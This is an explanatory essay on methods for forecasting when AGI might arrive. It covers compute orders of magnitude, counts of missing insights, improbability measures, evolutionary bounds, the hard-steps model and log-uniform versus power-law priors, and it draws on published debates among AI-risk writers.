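# Estimating progress toward AGI by counting remaining orders of magnitude and conceptual breakthroughs

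## The argument and its parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a capable human. There is no agreed method for forecasting when someone will build one. One approach treats building AGI as a search. Very few of all the programs and machines that people could build would be generally intelligent, and researchers have already searched part of that space. A forecaster who knew how much was left and how fast researchers were moving could say roughly when they would succeed. These forecasters usually express what is left as a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or missing ideas.

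Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence is a rare outcome of a search: most of the designs that a search could try do not work.
2. The search has already covered part of the distance to a working design, and forecasters can measure that part.
3. Forecasters can measure the rest of the distance in the same unit.
4. They know how fast the search is crossing it.
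5. Therefore they can derive a date for AGI, or a probability that it arrives by a given date.

The researcher Carl Shulman has made a closely related argument, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a writer on AI risk, quotes and answers in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). Shulman observed that the computing power spent on machine learning was growing four times as fast as it had for most of the history of AI. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, so he argued that AGI is more likely to arrive in a given year if developers pass through many of the possible amounts that year. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning if all the necessary inputs are growing. He thinks at least one is growing only a little: the supply of people doing deep original work on what intelligence is.

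### The terms

Writers in this debate define AGI differently. Benson-Tilsen uses the term for a system that affects the world as much as humanity does, and in the same way, by figuring out how to figure things out. Abram Demski, another researcher concerned with AI risk, is his opponent in the written debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski applies "AGI" to the fairly general language models that already existed in 2025. He uses "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for systems that can do almost anything better than humans, so his percentages refer to a higher bar than the definition above.

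A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute is an amount, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from the same year, peaks at about 1.56 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in one common number format. At that speed, one A100 would have needed about 64 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would have needed a little over three weeks.

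An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A training run of 3.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's. The distance between two quantities in orders of magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so it need not be a whole number. A doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence. No prior is neutral. A person who knew only that AGI does not yet exist might spread the probability of its arrival evenly over all future years, which sounds humble but nearly rules out AGI in the next thousand years. It can also be unclear where the prior ends and the evidence begins. Benson-Tilsen starts by observing that piles of steel do not turn into bridges by accident. Demski objects that almost everything in the modern world looks remote from that starting point. He argues that before using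 such a prior on AI, a forecaster needs to update it on the facts that the planet has intelligent life and is a few centuries past an industrial revolution and a few decades into a computing one.

A conceptual breakthrough, or insight, is a new idea that makes possible what more resources alone would not. Benson-Tilsen's examples of significant ideas about intelligence are gradient descent (adjusting a model in small steps that reduce its error), search, probability distributions and universal computation. Benson-Tilsen has in mind the kind of idea that most people never have and a genius has several times in a lifetime. Demski sets a lower bar, counting two "big pivots" in language models in the four years or so before the debate: training on human feedback, which turned raw text predictors into chat assistants in 2022, and training on problems with checkable answers, which produced the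 "reasoning" models of 2024. Two forecasters with such different thresholds could agree on every event in the history of AI and still count different numbers of breakthroughs.

### Half the orders of magnitude and half the work

Suppose a project starts with 1 unit of something and needs 1,000,000, a distance of six orders of magnitude. At 1,000 units, the project has covered half that distance but has only 0.1% of the units it needs. The last order of magnitude, from 100,000 to 1,000,000, accounts for 90% of the total.

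How the quantity grows determines which of the two figures matters for a forecast. If it multiplies by ten every two years, the project took six years to reach 1,000 and will need six more to finish. If it grows by 1,000 units a year, the project reaches 1,000 within the first year and finishes 999 years later. "Halfway in orders of magnitude" therefore means "halfway in time" only if growth stays multiplicative. Such growth gets harder to sustain because the second half requires adding a thousand times as many units as the first.

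The same ambiguity affects any percentage in this field. A forecaster who says AI is 50% of the way to AGI may mean that it needs to double or to grow a thousandfold, or may have no unit in mind.

### What the premises assume

The rarity in the first premise depends on how the search picks its candidates. Benson-Tilsen gives the extreme case of a laptop that writes and runs a random program every five minutes. It would produce AGI eventually, but that is basically no evidence about when anyone will build it. In a discussion titled *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a commenter says blind search would be the right model only if every candidate design were equally likely to work and the searcher learned nothing from a failed design about where to look next. No method could then beat trying the candidates one by one. The commenter calls those assumptions ridiculous, and they clearly fail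 for engineering, since developers run small experiments to decide what to try at larger scale.

In the steel example, Demski argues that a bridge is much more likely where people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen accepts that direction helps, and he expects humans to be able to make AGI about a million times faster than biological evolution made minds. But he claims that the builders still have to understand loads and steel. The rarity of working designs among random ones determines how long a blind search would take, so an estimate of how long people's directed search will take needs a different basis.

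Demski illustrates the second and third premises with two people watching water rise behind a dam. The water started at less than an inch, has risen exponentially for a long time, and is now several feet high. One person fears that it will soon overflow; the other answers that the top of the dam is very high. Measuring the water would not settle their disagreement, because it is about the height of the dam. Demski adds that in the case of AI, people also dispute the level, and even what should count as the level. This seems right, and it means that the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Some measures of past progress are easy to obtain, such as the compute that went into a model, but nobody has observed the level of progress at which AGI is reached, in any unit.

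The fourth premise concerns speed. Benson-Tilsen replies that language models improved quickly by distilling what humans had already written, and that the speed measured during this process is a poor guide to the speed afterwards. In his extension of the dam metaphor, the water now rising came from another dam upstream, which was recently opened all the way. Demski thinks that the water from upstream is nowhere near finished, and that it may burst the next dam by letting AI systems gather and implement every existing research idea.

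The speed of compute growth is the easiest to measure. Demski cites an estimate by the analyst Vladimir Nesov that the raw compute of leading training systems was growing about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. At that pace, roughly 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, three remaining orders of magnitude would take about five and a half years. Demski does not expect the pace to last much past 2030, because money and electricity will run short, and each further factor of ten would then take longer than the one before.

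Demski's own estimates show how little of a forecast may depend on one count. He would give superintelligence by July 2030 no more than a 10% chance if training runs grew 568-fold by then and nothing else about AI changed. His overall estimate for 2030 was 60% at one point in the debate and about 30% by the end. Most of even the 30% has to come from new training methods and from AI systems speeding up research, which a count of FLOP leaves out.

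### Two readings of one record

People who agree on the facts about AI's past can disagree widely about how much of the distance to AGI remains. One interpretation, from 2022, is that researchers had already captured a great deal of intelligence with very little effort. Language models at the time did a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text, too little to divide large numbers in a single step, yet they could write working code and passable stories. On this view, if such a crude method can do that much, the algorithm of intelligence may be simple and the remaining distance short.

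Benson-Tilsen holds that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through a very rich search, and that humans have found few of them. He thinks the success of language models revealed something surprising about the tasks as well as the models, because writing fluent text turned out to require less general intelligence than people had supposed.

### Compute, capability and ideas

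Forecasters who try to quantify the distance to AGI count one of three things. Compute is the easiest of the three to count, because developers or outside analysts can estimate the FLOP used to train a given model. Many forecasters adjust the figure for improvements in algorithms and call the result effective compute. To calculate how much more compute is needed, they also need an estimate of the total FLOP that would suffice for AGI, which past training runs do not provide.

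Capability is closer to what people want to know but harder to express in units. Demski ranks successive models by the school level of their writing, from GPT-1 in 2018 at roughly elementary school to Claude 3 Opus in 2024 at roughly graduate school, but cautions that a model could do well on a mathematics exam and still make elementary mistakes in arithmetic. *10 quick takes about AGI*, though usually sceptical of forecasts based on biology, suggests listing the tasks that AI systems already do at roughly human level, such as vision and speech, and adding up the neurons that the brain devotes to them. The visual cortex, for example, has around 280 million. If the sum came to 20% of the brain's neurons, 80% of the distance would remain on a linear scale, but only a factor of five, or 0.7 of an order of magnitude, on a logarithmic one. At the growth rate Nesov estimated, compute would grow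 by that factor in less than a year and a half. Neither the linear nor the logarithmic figure accounts for the possibility that the remaining neurons do something harder to reproduce.

Benson-Tilsen considers the number of missing ideas decisive, but he wrote in 2023 that he did not know how many insights were still needed. They may be impossible to count even after AGI is built. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes two ways in which hard problems get solved. Sometimes a clever reframing makes the difficulty vanish, and sometimes a long grind ends with nothing left to do and no moment at which the difficulty was overcome. If AGI comes by the grind, people looking back for the key insights may not find any.

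If the missing insights are distinct enough to count, a simple calculation can turn their number into an estimated date. Benson-Tilsen suggests starting with Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for a set number of events that arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If insights came once a decade on average, the mean wait would be ten years for one missing insight and thirty for three. He would mix several of these distributions, then adjust the timescale for how many people are likely to be doing original AI research.

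## Measuring how improbable a working design is

The claim that working designs are rare needs a scale. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a weight for each outcome. If the outcomes are finite in number and have equal weights, the calculation is a matter of counting. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and divide by the total. If that fraction is *p*, then

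improbability = −log₂ *p* bits, or −log₁₀ *p* orders of magnitude.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so *p* is 1/4 and the improbability is 2 bits. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved, the improbability is six orders of magnitude, or 19.9 bits. One order of magnitude is about 3.32 bits, because 2 to the power 3.32 is about 10.

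Yudkowsky interprets the figure as how surprising the outcome would be if nothing had been steering toward it. For AGI, the outcomes are designs, and *p* is the share good enough to count as AGI. A looser definition of AGI includes more designs, which lowers the improbability.

### Rarity and difficulty

A lock with 30 dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10³⁰ combinations. If exactly one opens it, the improbability of that combination is 30 orders of magnitude, or about 100 bits. A machine that blindly tried a billion combinations a second could take up to 32 trillion years to find it.

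Now suppose each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. A burglar can solve the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries each, so the difficulty falls from 10³⁰ tries to at most 300. The improbability stays the same, because only one of the 10³⁰ combinations works.

Feedback can also be partial. If the lock clicks only when a group of three neighbouring dials is right, the burglar needs at most 10,000 tries, 1,000 for each of the ten groups. With groups of ten dials, the maximum is 30 billion. The number of tries depends mostly on how many dials the burglar has to get right at once to hear a click, which can't be determined from the total improbability.

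A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials and seems to reflect mainly the size of the problem space. Yudkowsky had already told another commenter that he was not trying to measure effort, since one kind of search can get stuck where another succeeds immediately. That seems a fair defence, because the formula is meant to measure only rarity.

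The biologist Richard Dawkins made the same distinction for evolution in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), between single-step selection and cumulative selection. His target was a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, one of about 10⁴⁰ possible strings of that length in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Dawkins wrote a program that copied a random string with occasional errors, kept whichever copy was closest to the target, and repeated the process. In one run it reached the line in 43 generations. Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it compares each string with a distant goal and evolution has none. Natural selection can keep a partial design only if it already helps its owner survive or reproduce.

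Training a neural network is also a search with feedback at each step. In *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, software developer Steve Newman cites an estimate that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. If each takes up 16 bits, the number of possible settings is a 1 followed by roughly 8.7 trillion zeros. OpenAI still found a good setting because gradient descent calculates, for every parameter at once, which direction of change would reduce the model's error. Researchers looking for a better architecture or training method have no such signal for each choice. They run an experiment, compare the results and guess which change was responsible. The improbability of a good set of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find a good training method.

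### The choice of space and weights

Suppose the owner of the 30-dial lock always sets it to three ten-digit phone numbers from an address book with 100 entries. A burglar who knows this can give every other combination a weight of zero, which leaves only 100³ to consider. The improbability is then six orders of magnitude instead of 30, even though the lock is the same.

Which candidates are included has a similar effect. If the manufacturer adds ten dials that must all stay at zero, the improbability rises by ten orders of magnitude, even though anyone who knows the rule can ignore the new dials. If the new dials do nothing, the improbability stays the same, because every working combination now comes in 10¹⁰ versions.

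When outcomes are continuous, someone also has to decide how finely to divide the range, or the best outcome can score infinitely many bits. In an example from *draft introduction to optimization*, the possible outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, all weighted equally, and lower is better. An outcome of 0.001 scores about ten bits, while exactly 0 scores infinitely many, even though it may be no better than 0.001 for practical purposes.

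For AGI, the candidates could be all strings of machine code, all programs that run without crashing, all neural networks that a given company could train, or all the proposals that a competent researcher might make. The fraction would differ between these choices, probably by many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to measure from their own level without noticing. A solution that a person finds easily seems probable to them, so they give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thought this was one reason many people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress, since machines still fell short of solutions that people found obvious.

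One attempt at a neutral weighting uses description length. Each design gets a weight that halves with every additional bit in the shortest program that produces it, so simpler designs count for more. The length depends on the programming language, and somebody could even define a language in which a complete AGI is a single instruction. By a standard theorem, switching languages changes the length by no more than a fixed constant, roughly the size of a program that translates one into the other. Mathematicians can often ignore this constant because they study what happens as descriptions get longer and longer, but it matters to a forecaster interested in one particular design. A translator of only 1,000 bits, the size of about 125 characters of plain text, could change a design's weight by 301 orders of magnitude.

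Another approach is to assume nothing about which designs are good. The no-free-lunch theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, shows that all search methods that never repeat a candidate, including blind guessing, perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to designs. Assuming nothing therefore leads back to the blind-search assumptions that the commenter in *Computation complexity of AGI design* called ridiculous. If those assumptions are false, the real scores must have some structure, and any sensible weighting has to include a guess about what it is.

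The formula can still serve as an ideal to approximate, which is how Yudkowsky offered it. He expected that people would be unable to calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems. But a claim that AGI is improbable by some number of orders of magnitude has no definite meaning until the forecaster specifies the space and the weights. Subtracting one person's estimate of past progress from another's estimate of the total also makes sense only if both used the same space and weights.

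### Evolution as an upper bound

Nobody can count the designs in any of these spaces, but evolution is known to have found general intelligence without foresight or any understanding of what it was building. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that evolution therefore sets an upper bound on how hard it is to think up the algorithms for abstract reasoning. The algorithms also had to fit into a brain of about a litre, so they cannot be too complicated in an absolute sense.

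A commenter replied that evolution "thinks" completely differently from people and had an unimaginably vast amount of physical computation to work with. Another said that evolution's success shows that intelligence is possible, but not that it is easy. The author answered that a few billion years of wasteful trial and error on a single planet did not seem so vast, and guessed that reproducing it might take a planet-sized or even solar-system-sized supercomputer running for a few years. This guess sets an upper bound, but someone who accepts it could still think that AGI is centuries away. The bound becomes more useful with an estimate of how much more efficiently people can search than evolution did. Making that estimate is the hard part of converting evolution's work into FLOP.

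Evolution's search was too small to have been blind. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimates that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived on Earth. If each creature were an independent random guess, 10⁴⁰ guesses could be expected to find a design with an improbability of up to about 40 orders of magnitude, or 133 bits. Newman puts the human genome at a few billion bits and reasons that, after allowing for junk DNA and instructions that build the rest of the body, the brain's design probably reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that evolution has optimized. If even 100 million of those were independent yes-or-no choices that all had to be right, their combined improbability would be 30 million orders of magnitude, so evolution must have found most of them a few at a time.

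Newman uses the genome as a rough measure of how much design a mind needs. He doubts that the design of current language models includes anything like hundreds of millions of carefully optimized decisions, and concludes that it is very crude. The comparison is suggestive, but there are several reasons to be careful with it:

- The genome's length gives only a maximum for the improbability. Among all strings of a given length, at least one produces an intelligent creature, and many others probably would too.
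- A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, a body to grow in and years of experience. As with programming languages, the length of the description depends on how much the reader already contains.
- Developers write the training program, and training then sets the parameters using an enormous amount of text. A developer may therefore get from data some of what evolution had to put in the genome.

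Newman also notes that AI developers can give one model far more data and computing power than a child ever gets. A crude design might be enough with those advantages, so the number of optimized decisions in the genome does not measure how many decisions AI researchers still have to make.

### Observers exist only where evolution succeeded

The evolutionary bound assumes that the evolution of intelligence on Earth was not an extraordinary fluke. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines this assumption with two scenarios. In one, evolution can reach human-level intelligence by a smooth path of small improvements, and does so on most planets that have life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that evolution reaches it on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets. In both scenarios, every civilization that looks into its past will find that evolution produced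 its ancestors, because planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have no one to observe the failure.

The second scenario would make the evolutionary bound nearly useless. To recreate evolution's search reliably, engineers would have to repeat the history of life on about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, which would add a thousand orders of magnitude to the work. Whether a person's own existence is evidence against this scenario depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, and Shulman and Bostrom consider two leading answers.

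One answer is the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. In either scenario, every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that we do too does not favour either one. The other answer adds the self-indication assumption, under which the fact that you exist favours hypotheses with more observers like you. The scenario in which intelligence evolves easily has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with such observers, so someone who initially considered the two equally likely would end up favouring it by that factor, and even evidence favouring the other scenario by a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter.

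Some people will object to deriving such a strong claim about biology from the self-indication assumption and almost no biology. The assumption also makes a person certain that there are infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave this any nonzero probability. Shulman and Bostrom do not settle whether to accept it. A forecaster who rejects it needs evidence that the selection effect does not distort.

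Some of that evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The selection effect guarantees that people will find every step necessary for human intelligence in their own ancestry, but not on other branches. Octopuses have complex memory and use tools, though their last common ancestor with humans, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also developed considerable intelligence on separate branches. This counts against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to brains like these.

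It leaves other possibilities open. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which may have required great luck to evolve, and they may also have inherited some obscure genetic feature that made later intelligence possible. Their brains may work in ways that do not scale up to human abilities, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks. No other lineage is known to have independently gone from animal to human intelligence, perhaps because that last stretch is very hard, or because humans drove their closest competitors to extinction and left no room for others.

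### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution may also be evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took a substantial fraction of the Sun's lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to a star's lifetime. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared much earlier. Carter therefore thought it was probably much longer, in which case time runs out on most planets before intelligence evolves, and it tends to appear late on the few where it does.

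He attributed the long expected time to a small number of "hard" steps. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. In the model, the steps must happen in order, and each has a constant, very small chance of happening in any given year once the previous one is complete.

Suppose that *n* hard steps all happen within a period *T*. Because each step has the same small chance in every year, any ordered set of dates for the steps is about as likely as any other. A harder step makes overall success less likely, but it reduces the probability of every set of dates by the same factor. Among the rare successes, the dates are therefore distributed like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces, with an average length of

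*T* / (*n* + 1).

The last piece is the time between the final step and the end of the period. With two hard steps in six billion years, for example, each piece averages two billion years, whether both steps would normally take a trillion years or one would take a trillion and the other a quadrillion. The same reasoning gives the rule in *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps* that the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows as *tⁿ*.

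In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson illustrates the effect with five locks that a person has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the people who succeed, the two easiest locks take about their usual times, but the three hardest each take about a quarter of an hour. Replacing the 100-hour lock with one that normally takes a million years would make success much rarer without noticeably changing the times of those who succeed. Someone who saw only those times could not tell how hard the three hardest locks were.

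Similarly, the dates of the great transitions in Earth's history cannot show whether a transition was somewhat unlikely or almost impossible, because people can observe only a history that ended in success before a deadline. AI research is different, since people would still exist to observe it if it had made no progress since 1950. The spacing of past advances in AI can therefore be evidence of how hard they were.

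The model limits the number of hard steps. With very many steps, the average gap would be short, and intelligence would usually appear just before the planet became uninhabitable. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight, and that at most one has occurred in the six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. If so, luck cannot have sped up the evolution of the brain through hundreds of separate improbable innovations.

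These limits depend on how well the simple model fits. *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the result to branching paths with steps of varying difficulty, but warned against relying too much on simple models. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* adds disasters that can undo a step. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, a history that succeeds despite such disasters is likely to have moved quickly through the vulnerable steps, so the basic model would underestimate the number of hard steps.

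### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether any of the steps were hard. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.93 billion that the model predicts for five hard steps in a habitable period of about 5.6 billion years.

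The match is less impressive than it looks, because the model predicts only that the gaps are equal on average. Individual gaps should vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 billion years for five steps, but the actual standard deviation is only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. With so few gaps, this evenness could be due to chance, but people may also have tended to choose candidate steps that are evenly spaced.

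The main reason to think the candidates were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other possible explanations. Evidence of earlier or parallel attempts may have disappeared. For example, the ancestors of algae and plants acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from a different bacterial lineage about 100 million years ago. Many biologists treated the first event as unique. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that the event had happened twice. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have filled the available niche, or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could repeat the step.

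Mills and colleagues attribute the long delay to the planet's slow transformation. People need at least 53–59% of today's atmospheric oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only the last 9% or so of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less of it. On this account, each step may have been fairly likely once conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model, and they propose a test. If they are right, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

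In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson objects that an account of this kind has to explain why the steps are roughly evenly spaced, and why the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable is about as long as a typical gap between steps. He thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He adds that even with only one hard step, Carter's reasoning would still apply to the time that remains after subtracting the delays. The objection has some force, but it relies on an even spacing that the hard-steps model does not strongly predict.

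The disagreement affects how much forecasters can learn about AGI from evolution. If Mills and colleagues are right, a lack of oxygen held evolution back for much of its four billion years, a constraint that doesn't apply to AI development. The search itself would then have been much easier than its length suggests. If Carter is right, Earth's history contains a few steps of unknown and possibly enormous difficulty, but these would matter to AI developers only if they involved intelligence itself. The origin of life and of photosynthesis could have been almost impossible without making AGI any harder, since computers need neither.

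## Turning orders of magnitude into a probability of arrival

The rarity of working designs and the history of evolution leave the difficulty of AGI uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but a forecaster can still turn that uncertainty into a probability of arrival. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt described a way to do this in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* and presented the same models in an Oxford lecture, *Prioritising under uncertainty* (2014).

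The method is for problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers and creating machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but the method isn't meant for it because planners could estimate the cost fairly well.

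He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, *D*, and that a project solves none of the problem until it has used *D* units of resources, when it solves all of it. This suits a mathematical proof better than AI, where systems become useful long before they can do every task. But once a forecaster has chosen a definition of AGI, *D* can stand for the training compute at which a system first meets that definition.

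Cotton-Barratt also gives a rough test of whether someone knows little enough about *D* to use the method. They should not give *D* more than a 30% chance of lying between *X* and 10*X*, for any amount *X*. A person who passes should spread their probability widely and smoothly over the possible orders of magnitude. He approximates that spread with a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b* the same chance of containing *D*. In the example he draws, the approximation is rarely off by much more than a factor of two across the middle of the range.

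### With an upper bound

Before the project starts, the chance that *D* is below some amount *y* is the share of the box that lies below *y*:

log(*y*/*a*) / log(*b*/*a*).

Now suppose the project has reached *x* and failed. The failure rules out every value of *D* up to *x*, and the probability is still spread evenly over the part of the box between *x* and *b*. The chance of success on reaching *y* is therefore

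log(*y*/*x*) / log(*b*/*x*).

The lower limit has dropped out of the formula, but the result still depends heavily on the upper limit, *b*. Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without producing AGI, and the largest run grows fivefold each year, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. One candidate for *b* is 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems did in the course of evolution. That leaves 14.3 orders of magnitude, so the chance of AGI in the first year is 0.7/14.3, or about 5%. If *b* is 10³⁰ FLOP, only 3.3 orders of magnitude are left and the chance is about 21%.

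The chance that AGI arrives in the next year then goes up with each year it doesn't arrive. Each year still covers 0.7 orders of magnitude, but that is a growing share of the orders of magnitude that remain.

### Without an upper bound

A forecaster might instead claim to know nothing at all about the scale of the problem. Cotton-Barratt reasons that such a person should not treat any particular amount of resources as special, and that this leads to a power law. Once *x* has failed, the chance that *D* is greater than *y* is (*x*/*y*)*ᵏ*, where *k* is a positive number that sets how quickly the tail thins out. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution, and Fallenstein and Mennen had already proposed it for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI. The chance that the next order of magnitude is enough is

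1 − 10⁻*ᵏ*.

This time the chance doesn't depend on *x*, so it is the same for every order of magnitude, however many have already been tried without success. It is about 21% if *k* is 0.1 and 90% if *k* is 1.

To compare the two approaches, we can set *k* to about 0.031, which gives the same 4.9% chance in the first year as the bound of 10⁴¹. The table shows the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier.

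| Year | Largest run at end of year (FLOP) | Bound of 10³⁰ | Bound of 10⁴¹ | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 21% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 27% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 58% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 100% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10³³ | – | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 4.8 × 10⁴⁰ | – | 68% | 4.9% |

Two forecasters who used the last two columns would agree about the first year. But after 19 years without AGI, one would give it a 68% chance of arriving in the twentieth year and the other 4.9%. The first forecaster has no extra evidence that AI is about to succeed. Their estimate is higher only because the bound rules out larger compute requirements, whereas the second forecaster started with a 36% chance that AGI would need more than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

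A forecaster who got close to the bound without seeing AGI would probably start to doubt the bound, and the calculation can include that doubt from the beginning. When a commenter asked how long someone should expect to practise a Harry Potter spell before it worked, Cotton-Barratt agreed that his model assumes the task is possible and said the box model could handle the other possibility fairly simply. Even fairly modest doubt greatly lowers the chance of AGI in later years. Suppose a forecaster today puts 80% on the box that ends at 10⁴¹ FLOP and 20% on AGI being impossible or needing more. The chance for the first year is then 3.9%, and the chance for the twentieth, if AGI has not arrived by then, is 15% instead of 68%.

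### What could justify a bound

Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find it easier to estimate the width of the box than to choose *k*. He suggests estimating *k* from a very broad class of problems that people have already solved. A commenter asked whether the difficulty of any such set of problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution, and Cotton-Barratt answered that he had not really been defending that distribution. It is reasonable to prefer the box for convenience, but that is no reason to think a particular bound is true.

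A known but resource-intensive method of solving the problem would be a reason not to spread the probability evenly. Cotton-Barratt's example is a goal that a slow, repetitive procedure is sure to achieve with 100,000 units of resources, though nobody knows whether a quicker way exists. The probability should then be spread over the smaller amounts, with a spike at around 100,000. For AGI, the slow procedure would be to run something like evolution on computers. If that were certain to work at 10⁴¹ FLOP, some of the probability should move from the middle of the flat distribution to a spike at its end, and the yearly chance of AGI before then would be lower than the flat distribution implies.

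Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that a big enough artificial evolution would eventually find AGI. But he argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that getting one to work would take significant new ideas and a massive engineering effort. He expects that a first attempt would produce basically nothing, and he suspects that shortcuts meant to save compute would often rule out possibilities the search needed. If he is right, 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough only for people who already know how to set up such a search.

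Both formulas also leave out what researchers can observe directly. Cotton-Barratt points out that everybody can tell that spending another $100 on fusion today won't solve it today, even though nobody knows how hard fusion is. Similarly, someone who can see that current AI systems lack important abilities has reason to assign the next small increase in compute a lower probability of producing AGI than the formulas do.

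### Years in which inputs grow fast

Under either prior, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude of compute developers cross that year, as in Shulman's argument from the fourfold speed-up in compute growth. If developers crossed a quarter as many orders of magnitude each year as in the example, compute would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 5, and the chance for the first year would be about 1.2% instead of 4.9% under both the power law and the bound of 10⁴¹. Shulman's conclusion therefore doesn't require a bound, which makes it more robust than any particular percentage.

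Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a stronger conclusion in *Situational Awareness* (2024), summing up the prospects for AGI as "this decade or bust". He argued that several sources of growth are available only once. Companies can raise spending on a training run from a trivial sum to a noticeable share of the economy, but after that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers can specialize their products for AI, and researchers can find the easier improvements to algorithms, but these gains run out too. Developers would therefore cross more orders of magnitude this decade than over several later decades, and if AGI doesn't arrive by the end of this one, it might be a long way off.

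Demski expects the same pattern for superintelligence. He thinks the chance of it arriving in a given year will plummet when compute growth slows, around 2030 and perhaps as early as 2028. One reason is that slower growth spreads the same probability over more years. The other is that if nothing dramatic has happened by then, that is some evidence against deep learning, the approach behind current AI, especially for someone who had strongly expected it to succeed. He acknowledges that investors might lose interest in 2029 even though a training run ten times larger would have been enough.

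The size of the drop depends on the prior. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for four years and then only doubles every two years. With the bound of 10⁴¹, the yearly chance falls from 5.7% in the fourth year to 1.3% in the fifth. With the power law, it falls from 4.9% to 1.1%. With the bound of 10³⁰, it falls from 58% to 30% and then rises again, because only half an order of magnitude is left and even slow growth will cover that in less than four years. So the slowdown alone makes AGI or superintelligence unlikely in the years after 2030 only for someone who thinks the compute required could be far above the level reached by then.

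### Inputs that grow slowly

Benson-Tilsen argued against Shulman that one necessary input, deep original work on intelligence, is growing only a little. The field has many new researchers, but their ideas are correlated, and many of them are scaling up, applying or varying what already exists. Adding people also does little to speed up a series of insights when each depends on the one before.

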